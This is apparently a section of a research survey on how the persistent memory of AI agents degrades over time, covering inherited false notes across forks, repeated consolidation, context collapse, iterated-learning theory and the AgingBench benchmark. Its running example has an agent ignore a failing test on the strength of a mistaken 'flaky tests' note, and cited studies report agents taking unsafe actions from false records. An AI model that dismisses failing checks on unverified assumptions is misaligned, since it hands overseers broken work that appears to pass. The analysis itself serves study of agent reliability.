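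### Deleting the original note

Suppose the shop's developers find agent A's entry in agent B's memory and delete it. The refund note stays, because it is a separate entry. So does the log of the session in which agent B ignored the failing test. Wang and colleagues state as a general rule that deleting a set of notes, and changing nothing else, leaves the trajectory store and every descendant outside that set intact. Even if the developers also delete the refund note, agent B could write it again from the session log.

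Deleting a log does not delete the notes made from it. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests this case by removing the exact source record, confirming that it is gone, and checking whether a model can recover the deleted information from an earlier summary. A complete deletion would have to trace and remove everything derived from an entry, which requires a record of what was derived from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, points out that systems that lose detail when they summarise have already destroyed that record. Claude Code's deletion of old transcripts has a similar effect.

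What a fork copies therefore affects how errors return. A Hermes-type clone has no session history, so it cannot relearn an old false lesson from its predecessor's logs, but it also cannot discover that its refund note came from the note about flaky tests. A fork that receives the logs has the evidence it needs to correct the error, but it could also draw the same false lesson from them again.

The damage need not be permanent, unlike a mutation in Haigh's model. Developers can delete descendants as well as parents, and an agent may never retrieve the affected logs again. Wang and colleagues therefore say their analysis does not show that long-run decline is inevitable or that the damage is irreversible.

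### Ten rounds with four kinds of memory

Wang and colleagues also compared agents that store notes with agents that do not. Each run follows a single agent's memory, without forks.

The agents worked on three text benchmarks: household tasks (ALFWorld), purchases in a simulated online shop (WebShop) and elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld). They ran on three models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. It then attempted a separate set of test tasks (134 in ALFWorld, 100 in WebShop and 60 in ScienceWorld) with its memory frozen. The researchers repeated every run with three random seeds.

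One design stored past records, another stored notes, and a third stored both. The fourth, Anti-Persistence, stored only records and outcomes, and discarded any guidance after a single use. Before each task, it either passed similar records straight to the agent or had the model write one of three kinds of guidance: action patterns from past successes, a plan from past successes, or warnings from past failures. It chose among these four modes mainly by how well each had worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call needed to write guidance.

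After the tenth round, mean success across the nine combinations of model and benchmark was 59.9 per cent for Anti-Persistence, 53.5 per cent for stored records, 49.0 per cent for stored notes and 49.3 per cent for records and notes together. Anti-Persistence also needed the fewest model calls on average. With Gemma on ScienceWorld, however, storing both records and notes did better, at 56.3 per cent against 54.1 per cent for Anti-Persistence. An agent with no memory averaged about 41 per cent, less than one that stored notes.

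These averages do not isolate the effect of keeping notes, because Anti-Persistence also involves choosing how to use the records. In a closer comparison, agents in both conditions wrote and used guidance, and the only difference was whether they then discarded it or stored it for later retrieval.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded | Gain from discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
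| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% | 28.0 points |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% | 6.7 points |

Storing the guidance cancelled nearly all the benefit of having a memory for Llama-4-Scout, but much less of it for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Stored guidance can lower success because the agent reads bad or irrelevant advice, even if it never writes another false note, so the comparison does not show how much of the loss came from false notes producing others.

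Another test suggests that reading notes can itself do considerable harm. On WebShop with Qwen3-Coder-Next, Wang and colleagues added notes screened by another model, GPT-5.5, to Anti-Persistence, and success fell from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent. The added set stayed frozen, so newly stored descendants of those notes cannot explain the drop. However, the same screening raised success from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent for an agent that stored all its notes. To isolate the effect of notes producing new notes, an experimenter could let an agent read its stored notes as usual but hide the resulting logs from the step that writes new ones.

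Results moved up and down over the ten rounds, with no general decline. Llama-4-Scout with both kinds of memory fell most clearly, especially on ScienceWorld, where it finished at 7.2 per cent, below its 9.4 per cent without memory. By then it was making only 1.15 model calls per task, compared with 5.25 when it stored records alone. This is consistent with an agent that gives up too early, although Wang and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause.

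Pruning did not reliably help. AutoRefine removes the lowest-scoring fifth of eligible notes every two rounds, but it beat plain note storage in only one of six combinations and matched it in another. It also retrieves and writes notes differently, so its results don't isolate the effect of pruning.

The most direct evidence on whether harmful notes produce others comes from tracing which notes were derived from which. Wang and colleagues flagged a note if the agent's success rate on test tasks was at least five percentage points lower when it retrieved the note than when it did not. In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark, notes with a flagged parent were flagged more often than other notes. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

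This is weak evidence that errors are inherited. An agent may retrieve some notes mainly on difficult tasks, which makes those notes look harmful. A parent note and its descendant that both concern the same difficult tasks could each be flagged without sharing any error. The test also included notes with as few as three retrievals, where one failure changes the success rate by 33 percentage points. Wang and colleagues give no group sizes, did not check the totals against the underlying logs, and present the result as an association consistent with reproduction.

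### Which mistaken notes do harm

Neutral mutations have no effect on fitness, so selection neither removes nor favours them, and they accumulate at the rate they arise. Many mistaken notes may be similarly neutral, because agents often ignore what they have stored.

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues altered agents' memories to see whether performance changed. They tested four memory systems on nine benchmarks, changing either the raw records or the "condensed experience", meaning notes distilled from those records. Damaging the raw records usually lowered performance, but damaging the notes usually made little difference. In one system for teams of agents, success on ALFWorld fell from 78.4 to 47.8 per cent when records of unrelated tasks replaced the relevant ones, but only to 77.6 per cent when meaningless symbols replaced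 the notes.

The raw records might have distracted the agents from the notes, so Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, which supplies only notes. Removing the notes section lowered success on all four groups of web tasks. Replacing the notes with irrelevant or meaningless text had little effect, and sometimes improved the results slightly. The agents seemed to benefit more from having a notes section than from what it contained. Zhao and colleagues attribute this neglect of the notes to vague wording, models' bias toward the immediate context, and tasks that models can already do from their training.

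These results are less informative about plausible falsehoods. In the printed example of a corrupted note, the damage is obvious debris, such as the word "CORRUPTED" followed by a number, and most of the original advice is still legible. A model can easily ignore the debris and use the advice. But a mistaken note such as "Integration tests are flaky" is fluent and specific, and nothing in its wording suggests that it is wrong.

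Zhao and colleagues also examined tasks that an agent completed without notes but failed with them. In one, a user asked what refund to expect for a cancelled order. A note advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible, so the agent skipped that page and reported $2,126.32. Without notes, it opened the details of a different order and gave the correct answer, $365.42. Other agents relied on outdated assumptions about a web page or stopped before checking their conclusions.

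In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) measured how often notes matter in ordinary coding work by following individual notes through 8,000 attempts to fix real software faults, using three memory systems. Depending on the system, 71.5 to 98.6 per cent of the notes in an average delivery were irrelevant to the task, and agents left 51.3 to 79.7 per cent of the relevant ones unused. Of the 714 notes that agents acted on, a judge model rated 421 as helpful, 16 as harmful and 64 as making no difference, and could not determine the effect of the other 213. These figures cover true and false notes together, but if agents use false notes as rarely as others, most false notes have no effect on any given task.

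Other evidence suggests that agents use retrieved notes more heavily. In the web-agent study that found mislabelled lessons in ReasoningBank, agents running on Gemini models mentioned at least one retrieved note in over 95 per cent of tasks, and those on GPT models did so in over 75 per cent. An agent can mention a note without depending on it, which may explain why the tampering experiments found so little effect in the same memory system. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents on real project histories, identified 115 failures in which a note visibly shaped the wrong decision. The agents tended to adopt the note as a solution without checking whether it fitted the task.

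A note that agents usually ignore can still be disastrous when a decision depends on it. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a stored record decision-critical if changing or removing it alone changes the agent's proposed action. They ran 150 coding cases, altering only the target record in each.

| Target record | Correct and safe outcomes | Cases with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
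| Correct | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| False | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |

Most of the drop in success came from lacking the true record, since removing the false one recovered only 6.6 points. The false record accounted for most of the unsafe actions. A small test by Wang and colleagues also found that lacking a good note can reduce success more than having a bad one. On 30 tasks, an agent succeeded in 40 per cent with correct skills, 23 per cent with none and 20 per cent with incorrect skills. The last two results differ by about one task.

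The comparison with neutral mutations therefore holds only for a given kind of work. Agent A's entry does little harm until a test catches a real fault, though even an unused false note may displace a true one in a small memory.

Ignored notes are also less likely to produce others through an agent's behaviour, because they do not affect the logs. They still count as parents in the provenance graph, which is another reason not to treat α as a rate of inheritance. But a developer who compares forks by their success on current tasks cannot detect them. Forks can carry ignored notes for many generations without performing any worse, and if the tasks then change, several of the notes may become harmful at once.

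## What repeated rewriting does to a memory

An agent's notes can get worse even if every record it learns from is correct and it never acts on a false note. The cause is consolidation, in which a model rewrites records or notes into shorter general lessons. Each rewrite leaves something out, and the next update starts from the shortened text.

Suppose agent A had found the real cause of the failing tests and written, "Wait about ten minutes for the test database to start before running the integration tests." At the next update, it merges this and a note about the payment service into "Make sure services have started before running tests." A later update shortens that to "Check the environment before testing." Each version fairly summarizes the one before, and none is false, but the last would not stop agent B from running the tests too early.

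*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested what repeated consolidation does to memories built largely from successful work. Each run follows one memory, without forks.

### Three ways a rewrite goes wrong

Many of the tests use ARC-AGI-style puzzles. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and writes a program that applies it. Zhang and colleagues generated puzzles from six families, which differ in which objects the rule affects, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame. A separate setting determines what happens to those objects. Because they know each puzzle's family, they can tell when a note mixes two families.

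Such mixing was frequent when the model had to consolidate at every update. In one run, GPT-5.4 received a puzzle whose rule was to keep the objects inside a frame and delete the rest. The model's note also told the solver to look outside the frame for an object of the same shape and, if there was one, mark the centre of the inner object. Those steps came from other families, and no family combined them. The model could keep the families apart when it was free to store records unmerged, but it needed 568 examples before its store covered all six.

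Merging can also replace the rules for all the families with the rule for just one. After ten passes through 19 puzzles from the six families, GPT-5.4's memory held a single note about frames. The researchers then gave it a new puzzle whose rule was to remove every object of one colour. It failed on all ten test grids with the note and solved all ten without it.

A rewrite can also strip a lesson of its conditions. One note from ScienceWorld, a set of elementary science experiments, advises that a lighter, fire source or oven may be necessary to change the state of a substance, which is useful for boiling water but misleading for freezing it. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a note told the agent to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared. The note didn't define "suitable", and it survived two further rounds of consolidation unchanged. When the researchers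 deleted it, GPT-5.4-mini completed 14 of 50 purchases correctly instead of 7, and GPT-5-mini completed 23 instead of 18. These results come from single runs, but both models also turned pages less than half as often without the note.

The loss of conditions is easiest to see in ExpeL, a system that scores each lesson by votes. Its top entry on household tasks began as specific advice for examining one object with another, such as looking at a vase under a lamp. By update 80 the entry recommended the simplest action that advances the current subgoal, and by update 200 it recommended actions that advance the current subgoal. Its score meanwhile rose from 28 to 99, because votes stay with an entry when its text changes. The highest-rated lesson in the memory now had almost no content, and much of its score came from votes for earlier wording.

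The opposite problem is a rule that fits only the cases seen. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly supplied puzzles from one family, accuracy held up on exact repeats but collapsed on simple variations. In a household example, the agent's note for tasks that involve heating an object and putting it away was to put the mug in the cabinet, although other tasks of the same type end at a countertop, a shelf or the fridge. That note came from a run with mixed tasks, so varied tasks can also produce overly narrow rules.

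### Streamed and one-pass updates

The researchers tested the effect of rewriting itself by keeping the records fixed and changing only how the model received them. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and supplied the correct solutions. In the one-pass condition, the model saw all the solutions together and wrote its notes in one update. In the streamed condition, it updated its notes after each puzzle.

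After ten rounds, the agent with streamed notes solved 10 of the 19 puzzles, or 53 per cent. With one-pass notes it solved 18, even after the model had refreshed them 50 times with all the solutions in view. (The paper's abstract gives 54 per cent as the share of puzzles failed, but its results show that this is roughly the share solved.)

The gap is smaller over ten repeat runs, which averaged 70.0 per cent for one-pass notes and 55.8 per cent for streamed notes. The starting figure of 100 per cent is also inflated, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and it had probably solved some by luck. A wider set of 33 puzzles, also run ten times, gives a fairer baseline.

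| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Notes after one pass through the puzzles | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Notes after ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one pass, the agent's average success rate had hardly changed, but it never solved 11 of the 33 puzzles. It must therefore have solved the other 22 about 83 per cent of the time. The notes had made it more reliable on those 22 but unable to solve the other 11. Over the next nine passes, it lost the ability to solve only two more puzzles, but its success rate on the remaining 20 fell to about 64 per cent.

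Other tasks show similar losses. On ALFWorld's household tasks, agents using streamed notes had success rates 17 to 38 points lower than agents using notes written in one pass. On WebShop, the researchers used Agent Workflow Memory, which turns records into step-by-step procedures. Success fell from 0.64 with 8 examples to 0.20 with 128, the same as with no memory.

### What the fixed records establish

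Both conditions used the same records, so poor records cannot explain why streamed notes did worse. Error reproduction, in which a false note shapes the experience behind a later note, cannot explain it either, because the records existed before the notes did. In a working agent, rewriting and error reproduction could both add errors.

In a control condition, the solver read the records themselves instead of lessons written from them. On 50 new puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 38.6 per cent without memory and 76.6 per cent with the recorded solutions, and its score with them did not decline as records accumulated. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 91 per cent of tasks with the records, 52 per cent with no memory, and between 57 and 75 per cent with three systems that write lessons. The records therefore contained useful information that was lost when the systems turned them into lessons.

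Keeping records did not always work better than writing lessons. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email and other apps, the best lesson-writing system slightly outperformed every version of the records for two of the four models. Some of the "raw" records were themselves summaries that a model had written once from each log, so in those cases the control removes the repeated merging but not the first paraphrase.

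To test whether a memory's length alone could confuse the solver, the researchers padded its input with unrelated puzzles to about 790,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Accuracy fell by less than four points. They then tried to find the source of the damage by restricting what each streamed update could do.

| What an update could do | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
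| Only add notes, with earlier notes in view | 50.0% |
| Add or delete notes, with earlier notes in view | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with earlier notes hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the records and write no notes | 76.6% |

These figures do not clearly support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that rewriting notes in place does the most damage. Forbidding rewriting gained 6.8 points, no more than the standard deviation between runs of the default method. Hiding the earlier notes gained another 20. When the model updates its notes after every puzzle, the larger problem seems to be that old notes influence the wording of new ones. Hiding the old notes stopped helping when the model received puzzles in batches of eight. It also led the model to write so many duplicates that they eventually exceeded the context window. The last 6.6 points, between hidden notes and no notes, reflect what the model loses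 when it first turns a solution into a lesson.

### Sudden collapse

A memory can also lose most of its content in one update. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this context collapse and reports an example from a system that rewrites its whole memory at every step. At step 60 the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy on AppWorld was 66.7 per cent. One step later the memory contained 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent achieved with no memory.

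The 2026 study found a similar event in a run on ALFWorld. At update 168 the memory held 50 notes, and the next update merged them into a single ten-step procedure of 1,960 characters. Success fell for each of the three models that used the memory, from 37 to 24 of 48 tasks in the worst case. A developer who forked the agent just after the merge, rather than just before it, would have given the successor one note instead of 50.

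To prevent such collapses, Zhang, Hu and colleagues store the memory as separate numbered items. A model proposes a few additions or corrections, and ordinary code inserts them and leaves the other items unchanged. The model no longer has to reproduce the whole text correctly at each step, but the new items can still be false or useless. In the 2026 tests, the same system's accuracy on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini fell 50 points from its peak by step 400, the largest drop there among seven memory systems. With Claude Sonnet 5, it fell 10 points.

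All seven systems declined from their peak in at least one setting. But random variation alone would produce some decline, because a run's last score cannot be higher than its best.

### Agents that manage their own memory

Fixed update rules might be the cause, so Zhang and colleagues also let a coding agent, OpenCode, inspect, revise and delete its notes freely. Each model ran with its maximum reasoning budget.

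| Model | No memory | Peak | Step of the peak | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

All four models improved, peaked and then declined. By step 400, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than they had without memory, GLM 5.2 did equally well, and Claude Sonnet 5 still did better. The test had only 50 puzzles, and GPT-5.5's peak was just one puzzle above its starting point. The declines were larger, at 5 to 11 puzzles, though they are again measured from the best score in each run.

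### Chains of retelling

"Telephone game" experiments isolate rewriting from everything else an agent does. A model retells a text and passes only its version to the next copy of the model, so no new evidence enters the chain.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), models translated short English documents into another language and back 100 times. One news item originally described a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. By round 10, a bus had been fined instead. By round 50, the bus was receiving compensation and there had been an explosion, which was still in the story at round 100.

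Accuracy generally fell gradually, at a rate that depended heavily on the language. In the news articles, it fell on average four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. Stricter instructions and less randomness in the model's choice of words slowed the distortion but did not stop it. Mohamed and colleagues used small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may translate more faithfully.

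Other features of a text stop changing. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 retellings from 20 starting texts. They measured each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length at the start and end of its chain, and fitted a straight line to each feature: final value = I + s × initial value. If s is between 0 and 1, values that start far apart end up closer together, and further retelling moves them towards I/(1 − s).

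For example, suppose the line for length has I = 480 characters and s = 0.2. After 50 retellings, a text of 400 characters grows to 560, and a text of 2,000 shrinks to 880. Another 50 retellings bring them to 592 and 656, and both continue to approach 600. Perez and colleagues call such a value an attractor, and found one for every combination of model, task and property. The attraction was weakest when models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, and stronger when they could take inspiration from it or continue it. The attractor's position depended on the model. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, and GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

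None of these four properties measures truth, so a story could settle at a constant length and tone while its facts kept changing, as they did in the translation chains.

### The prediction from iterated learning

In *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, a web article on the 2026 study, Zhang argues that each rewrite is a sample from the model's distribution of plausible text. Specific facts drop out because they are the least predictable part of the text, and the memory drifts towards the model's "prior over what a good lesson looks like".

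Cognitive scientists have a theory of this process called iterated learning, in which each learner in a chain forms a hypothesis from the previous learner's data, then produces data for the next. According to *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), a chain of ideal Bayesian learners converges on their prior, the probabilities they gave each hypothesis before seeing any data. On this theory, a memory would get worse only until it reflected the model's own assumptions.

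In the proof, a learner who sees data d adopts hypothesis h with the posterior probability P(h|d), which combines the prior P(h) with the evidence. If the previous learners' hypotheses already follow the prior, their data occur with overall probabilities P(d), and the next learner adopts h with probability Σ P(h|d)P(d), summed over all possible data. This sum equals P(h), so the next learner's hypotheses also follow the prior. Chains that start from a different distribution approach the prior, provided every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other.

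A made-up example shows how this differs from Muller's ratchet. A note records the cause of failing tests as either flaky tests or a slow database. Its loose wording points the next rewriter to the wrong cause one time in five. The model's training also gives it a prior probability of 0.7 for flaky tests. If the database is the real cause, a correct note has a 48 per cent chance of becoming false at the first rewrite and a 68 per cent chance of being false after three. But a false note has a 20 per cent chance of becoming true at the first rewrite. After many rewrites, 70 per cent of such notes list flaky tests as the cause, whichever cause they started with. Individual notes can still switch between the two causes after the proportions have settled.

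The chain may settle quickly. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* describes earlier work on a simple model of language evolution in which learners choose among n possible languages and stop gaining anything new after on the order of log n × log log n rounds. Squaring the number of languages would only slightly more than double that time.

The result depends on how learners choose between explanations. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) describes the assumption that all learners share the same posterior, and distinguishes models that choose at random in proportion to probability from models that choose deterministically. In the invented case, suppose the prior for flaky tests is 0.9 and the model always picks the more probable cause. After reading a note that points to the database, the model still gives flaky tests a probability of 69 per cent, so the first rewrite makes the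 note false. The chain then settles and no later rewrite corrects the error, which makes the loss permanent, as in Muller's ratchet.

Language models may also fall short of ideal learners in other ways, and *Eliciting the Priors* warns that the process can then degenerate, with models gradually forgetting improbable events. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) found that some features of language did not change steadily in one direction when models trained on their own output, though that training changes a model's weights rather than its notes.

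Unlike the chain in the theory, agent memory also receives new records. An ideal learner would use correct records to fix errors in its notes. GPT-5.4 received correct solutions throughout the puzzle experiments and still lost accuracy, so rewriting damaged its notes more than the new solutions improved them.

### Telling a plateau from a ratchet

Some of the existing curves do level off. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 ten times under each of six update schedules on the 50 new puzzles. Between steps 100 and 400, accuracy rose under three schedules and fell under three, with an average change of less than half a point. Final accuracy under all six was above the 38.6 per cent the model scored without memory.

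On ALFWorld, the researchers started with ten good notes written by GPT-5.4 and had a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, rewrite them 200 times. At their best, the three models that used the memory solved 35, 35 and 41 of 48 tasks. By the end they solved 15, 16 and 22, close to the 15, 15 and 19 they solved without memory. More than half the notes then opened with the same advice about using a desk lamp, which applied to only a sixth of the tasks.

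A flat curve is weak evidence that errors have stopped accumulating. Once notes are useless, further corruption may not reduce success, because the model can still use its training. Success also depends on how much the solver relies on its notes. In one test, an automatically revised prompt told the solver to treat them as tentative hints, and accuracy with a damaged memory rose from 47.9 to 66.3 per cent. A memory with room for 50 notes cannot hold more than 50 false ones, so the number of false notes would level off even in a perfect ratchet, where no error is ever removed.

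It would be more informative to count the mistaken notes directly and follow each one.

| Measurement | Errors accumulate irreversibly | The memory settles near the model's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Share of false notes after many updates | Rises until the memory is full of them | Levels off, perhaps well below the limit |
| Individual false notes | Stay false | Sometimes become true again, if the model's choices vary |
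| Memories that start good, bad and empty | The bad one never improves | All three become alike |
| A different model does the rewriting | Errors arrive faster or slower | The memory settles at a different level |

The closest existing count of bad notes building up in a memory comes from 15 successive ScienceWorld tasks. A model judged whether each note was too general or useless. A memory that combined all the tasks accumulated overgeneral notes about five times as fast as memories built separately for each task, and useless notes about 20 times as fast. The gap widened throughout. But these counts are running totals, which would keep rising even if the number of bad notes in the memory at any one time stayed the same.

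Any such comparison needs many separate runs. Each update to a memory depends on the one before, so 400 updates to one memory are not 400 independent observations. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which repeated a telephone game over 15 transmissions, adjusts its statistics for the same dependence between successive messages.

The 33-puzzle experiment offers some evidence of a systematic bias. Under Muller's ratchet, chance determines which mutations each line accumulates, so separate lines should differ in what they lose. But after one pass, the agent failed on the same 11 puzzles in all ten runs, which is too consistent to be chance. Those puzzles may have been the hardest to describe in a general lesson.

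Zhang and colleagues traced one note through repeated merging. It began as a procedure for keeping the objects inside a frame and sometimes mirroring them. An intermediate version had lost the mirroring, which did not return, and gained a recolouring step. In the final version, a shift in position had replaced the recolouring. The procedure for finding objects inside the frame survived almost unchanged, while the additional step kept changing to suit recent puzzles.

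## How memory fails in agents that run for many sessions

An agent that has been running for months can make mistakes even if its notes are intact. It may retrieve the wrong note from dozens of similar ones, or rely on a note that was once true but is now out of date. Whether a lineage declines as Muller's ratchet predicts depends on how much of the decline comes from damage that forks inherit and cannot undo.

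*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) describes AgingBench, a benchmark that separates four kinds of decline. Each run follows one agent's memory, without forks.

### Planted facts and fixed answers

AgingBench simulates a user who talks to an assistant over many dated sessions. A program inserts facts into otherwise ordinary conversations. In one history, the user mentions a library membership number, 46912, in the first session and later mentions other people's membership numbers, including an uncle's and a cousin's. Some facts also change. The user keeps moving to new coworking spaces, and the program inserts a sentence about each move.

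A dependency graph records which value replaced which, which statements compete with each other, and which facts an answer has to combine. The program uses this graph to compute the correct answer to every question at every point in the history. For example, the user's coworking space is ZenCubicle at session 8 and WhimsyHaven at session 100. An answer counts as correct if it matches the stored value with at most two extra words, so scoring needs no judge model. To check the questions, Zhu and colleagues gave a strong model, GPT-6 Sol, the whole history, and it answered 99 per cent correctly. When they had the same model review the questions one by one, it flagged 3.7 per cent as flawed.

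The experiments cover 10 memory systems, 6 scenarios (such as research, software planning and travel) and 6 models, in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. The main runs last 50 sessions, and the user states all the unchanging facts in the first eight.

### Four kinds of decline

**Compression** loses details when a model writes or rewrites the memory. A system called Summarize has the model rewrite its whole memory after every session, within a word limit. In session 4 of one history, the user mentioned being loyal to a cosmetics brand, VelvetEssence. The brand was still in the memory at session 30, but as the summary grew, the line had moved from 40 per cent of the way through the text to 93 per cent. Each of the next five rewrites exceeded the limit, so the software cut the excess from the end, and the brand was gone by session 35. Zhu and colleagues measure this kind of loss as the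 share of facts missing from the memory at session 50, which for Summarize was 88 per cent with GPT-4o mini and 56 per cent with the newer GPT-6 Luna.

**Interference** occurs when a fact is still in memory but similar entries keep the agent from retrieving it. Naive RAG keeps every conversation and searches them for relevant passages, yet its accuracy on facts that never changed fell by 37 percentage points between session 8 and session 50 with either GPT model. As more people's membership numbers accumulated, the search became more likely to return the wrong person's number. GPT-4o mini then usually gave that number instead of declining to answer, though its instructions discouraged declining because they required a bare value.

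**Revision** failures are answers that use a superseded value, such as last month's coworking space. MemoryOS, which files conversations under topics and builds a profile of the user, gave a value other than the current one for 87 per cent of changed facts with GPT-4o mini and 85 per cent with GPT-6 Luna. The test is severe, because each of these facts takes 24 values in 50 sessions. Questions about a fact's history are harder still. In 200-session runs with all the sessions in context, GPT-6 Luna correctly counted a fact's values in 92 per cent of cases when there were six, and in 6 per cent when there were thirty. It still named the current value 83 per cent of the time.

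**Maintenance** losses follow an operation on the agent, such as a change of model. At session 30, Zhu and colleagues left the memory unchanged but had a different model make all later updates. The model that answered questions stayed the same, and a paired run without the swap served as a control. A notebook begun by GPT-6 Luna lost an extra 18 per cent of its facts after GPT-4o mini took over. When GPT-6 Luna took over from GPT-4o mini, the loss was 21 points smaller than without the swap. Switching to a newer model can also increase the loss. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over from Haiku 4.5 in the Consolidating system, which folds older sessions into a summary of limited length, the memory lost an extra 64 per cent of its facts.

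The results for five of the systems with GPT-6 Luna show how the losses trade off.

| Memory system | Facts missing | Accuracy drop on facts still stored | Superseded answers | Extra loss after model swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (keeps all conversations) | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0 points |
| MemoryOS (files by topic) | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0 points |
| Mem0 (extracts single facts) | 8% | 18 points | 35% | 1 point |
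| Self-managed notebook | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |
| Consolidating (summary with a word limit) | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1 point |

Consolidating appears safe from a model swap only because it had already lost almost everything before the swap. Results also varied widely between histories. For Summarize, the extra loss after GPT-4o mini took over from GPT-6 Luna averaged 24 points, with a standard deviation of 50.

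Zhu and colleagues stress that no system had the lowest loss on all four measures. Their results also show that decline is not inevitable, at least over 50 sessions. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the self-managed notebook lost 1 per cent of its facts, and its accuracy on the rest fell by 3 points. It gave outdated answers for 4 per cent of changed facts, and the model swap caused no loss. The notebook's instructions set no limit on its length, whereas systems with a tight word limit lost facts under every model. An agent with room for only 8 to 15 entries, like Hermes, is probably closer to those systems.

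These scores may overstate how well all the systems remember, because a direct question names the fact it is about. Zhu and colleagues also phrased the questions as tasks, such as drafting an email to "my current nutritionist". Accuracy fell across the systems they tested, though most of the failed replies still looked complete.

### Finding the stage that failed

A wrong answer alone does not reveal whether the memory lost the fact, the search missed it or the model misread it. AgingBench therefore asks the same question under three conditions:

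1. The agent works as usual.
2. An ideal search replaces the agent's own, and returns every stored entry that contains the right answer or a competing one.
3. The agent receives the original passages from the conversations, so neither its search nor its notes can be at fault.

In conditions 2 and 3, the agent still has to pick the right answer from among competing ones. The gain in accuracy from condition 1 to condition 2 measures retrieval failures, the further gain in condition 3 measures writing failures, and the remaining errors are failures to use the evidence. If accuracy were 60, 80 and 97 per cent in the three conditions, retrieval would account for 20 points, writing for 17 and use for 3. Zhu and colleagues treat the result as evidence of which stage is likely failing, but not as proof of the cause.

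In one case, the user has a budget app, PennyTrack, that works with ZephyrBank, and a friend, Alex, has an app, CoinWatch, that works with StarlingBank. When asked at session 50 which bank the user's app works with, six of seven systems wrongly answered StarlingBank. Three of these six, including Naive RAG, answered correctly when their search was replaced with an ideal one. Naive RAG's own search had returned the sentences about both banks but not the one saying that CoinWatch was Alex's.

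Better search could not have helped the other three. Mem0 had stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was, and no entry linked ZephyrBank to PennyTrack. Summarize and Consolidating had dropped ZephyrBank. Only the self-managed notebook kept both apps, their owners and their banks, and it produced the right answer.

Models rarely failed to use clean evidence. GPT-6 Luna made errors on at most 3 per cent of questions at session 50 when it was given only the original passages. When the researchers mixed the same passages into the material each system normally supplied, the error rate rose to 20 per cent for Mem0 and 14 per cent for Consolidating, but stayed at 2 per cent for Naive RAG. Extracted and rewritten notes seem to mislead a model even when it also has the original passages.

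### Which failures resemble mutation

A lost detail or a false entry is the closest counterpart to a mutation, because a fork inherits it. In another AgingBench history, GPT-4o mini recorded VelvetEssence, a cosmetics brand, as the user's preferred store. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five, none of which mentioned the brand. A fork made after that update would start with no record of the brand and could recover the information only from the original conversations, if it received them, or by asking the user.

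A fact crowded out of search results is still in the memory. A fork would inherit the fact and the entries that crowd it out, so its searches would miss the fact too, but a better search method would make the fact retrievable in every fork at once. Haigh's model of Muller's ratchet has no such reversal. Crowding can still cause lasting damage through error reproduction.

Notes can also go stale when the world changes. Suppose agent A correctly writes that the shop's developers release code from a branch called "stable", and a month later they switch to another branch. The note becomes wrong in every fork on the same day, even though no fork's memory has changed. In Muller's argument, a larger population helps because some members escape each new mutation by chance. Having more forks does not help in this way, because the switch makes every copy of the note wrong. It helps only if one of the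 forks learns of the switch and records it. Restoring an older copy of the memory does not correct the note either, because that copy is also out of date. The nearest biological parallel is a change of environment that makes a harmless gene harmful.

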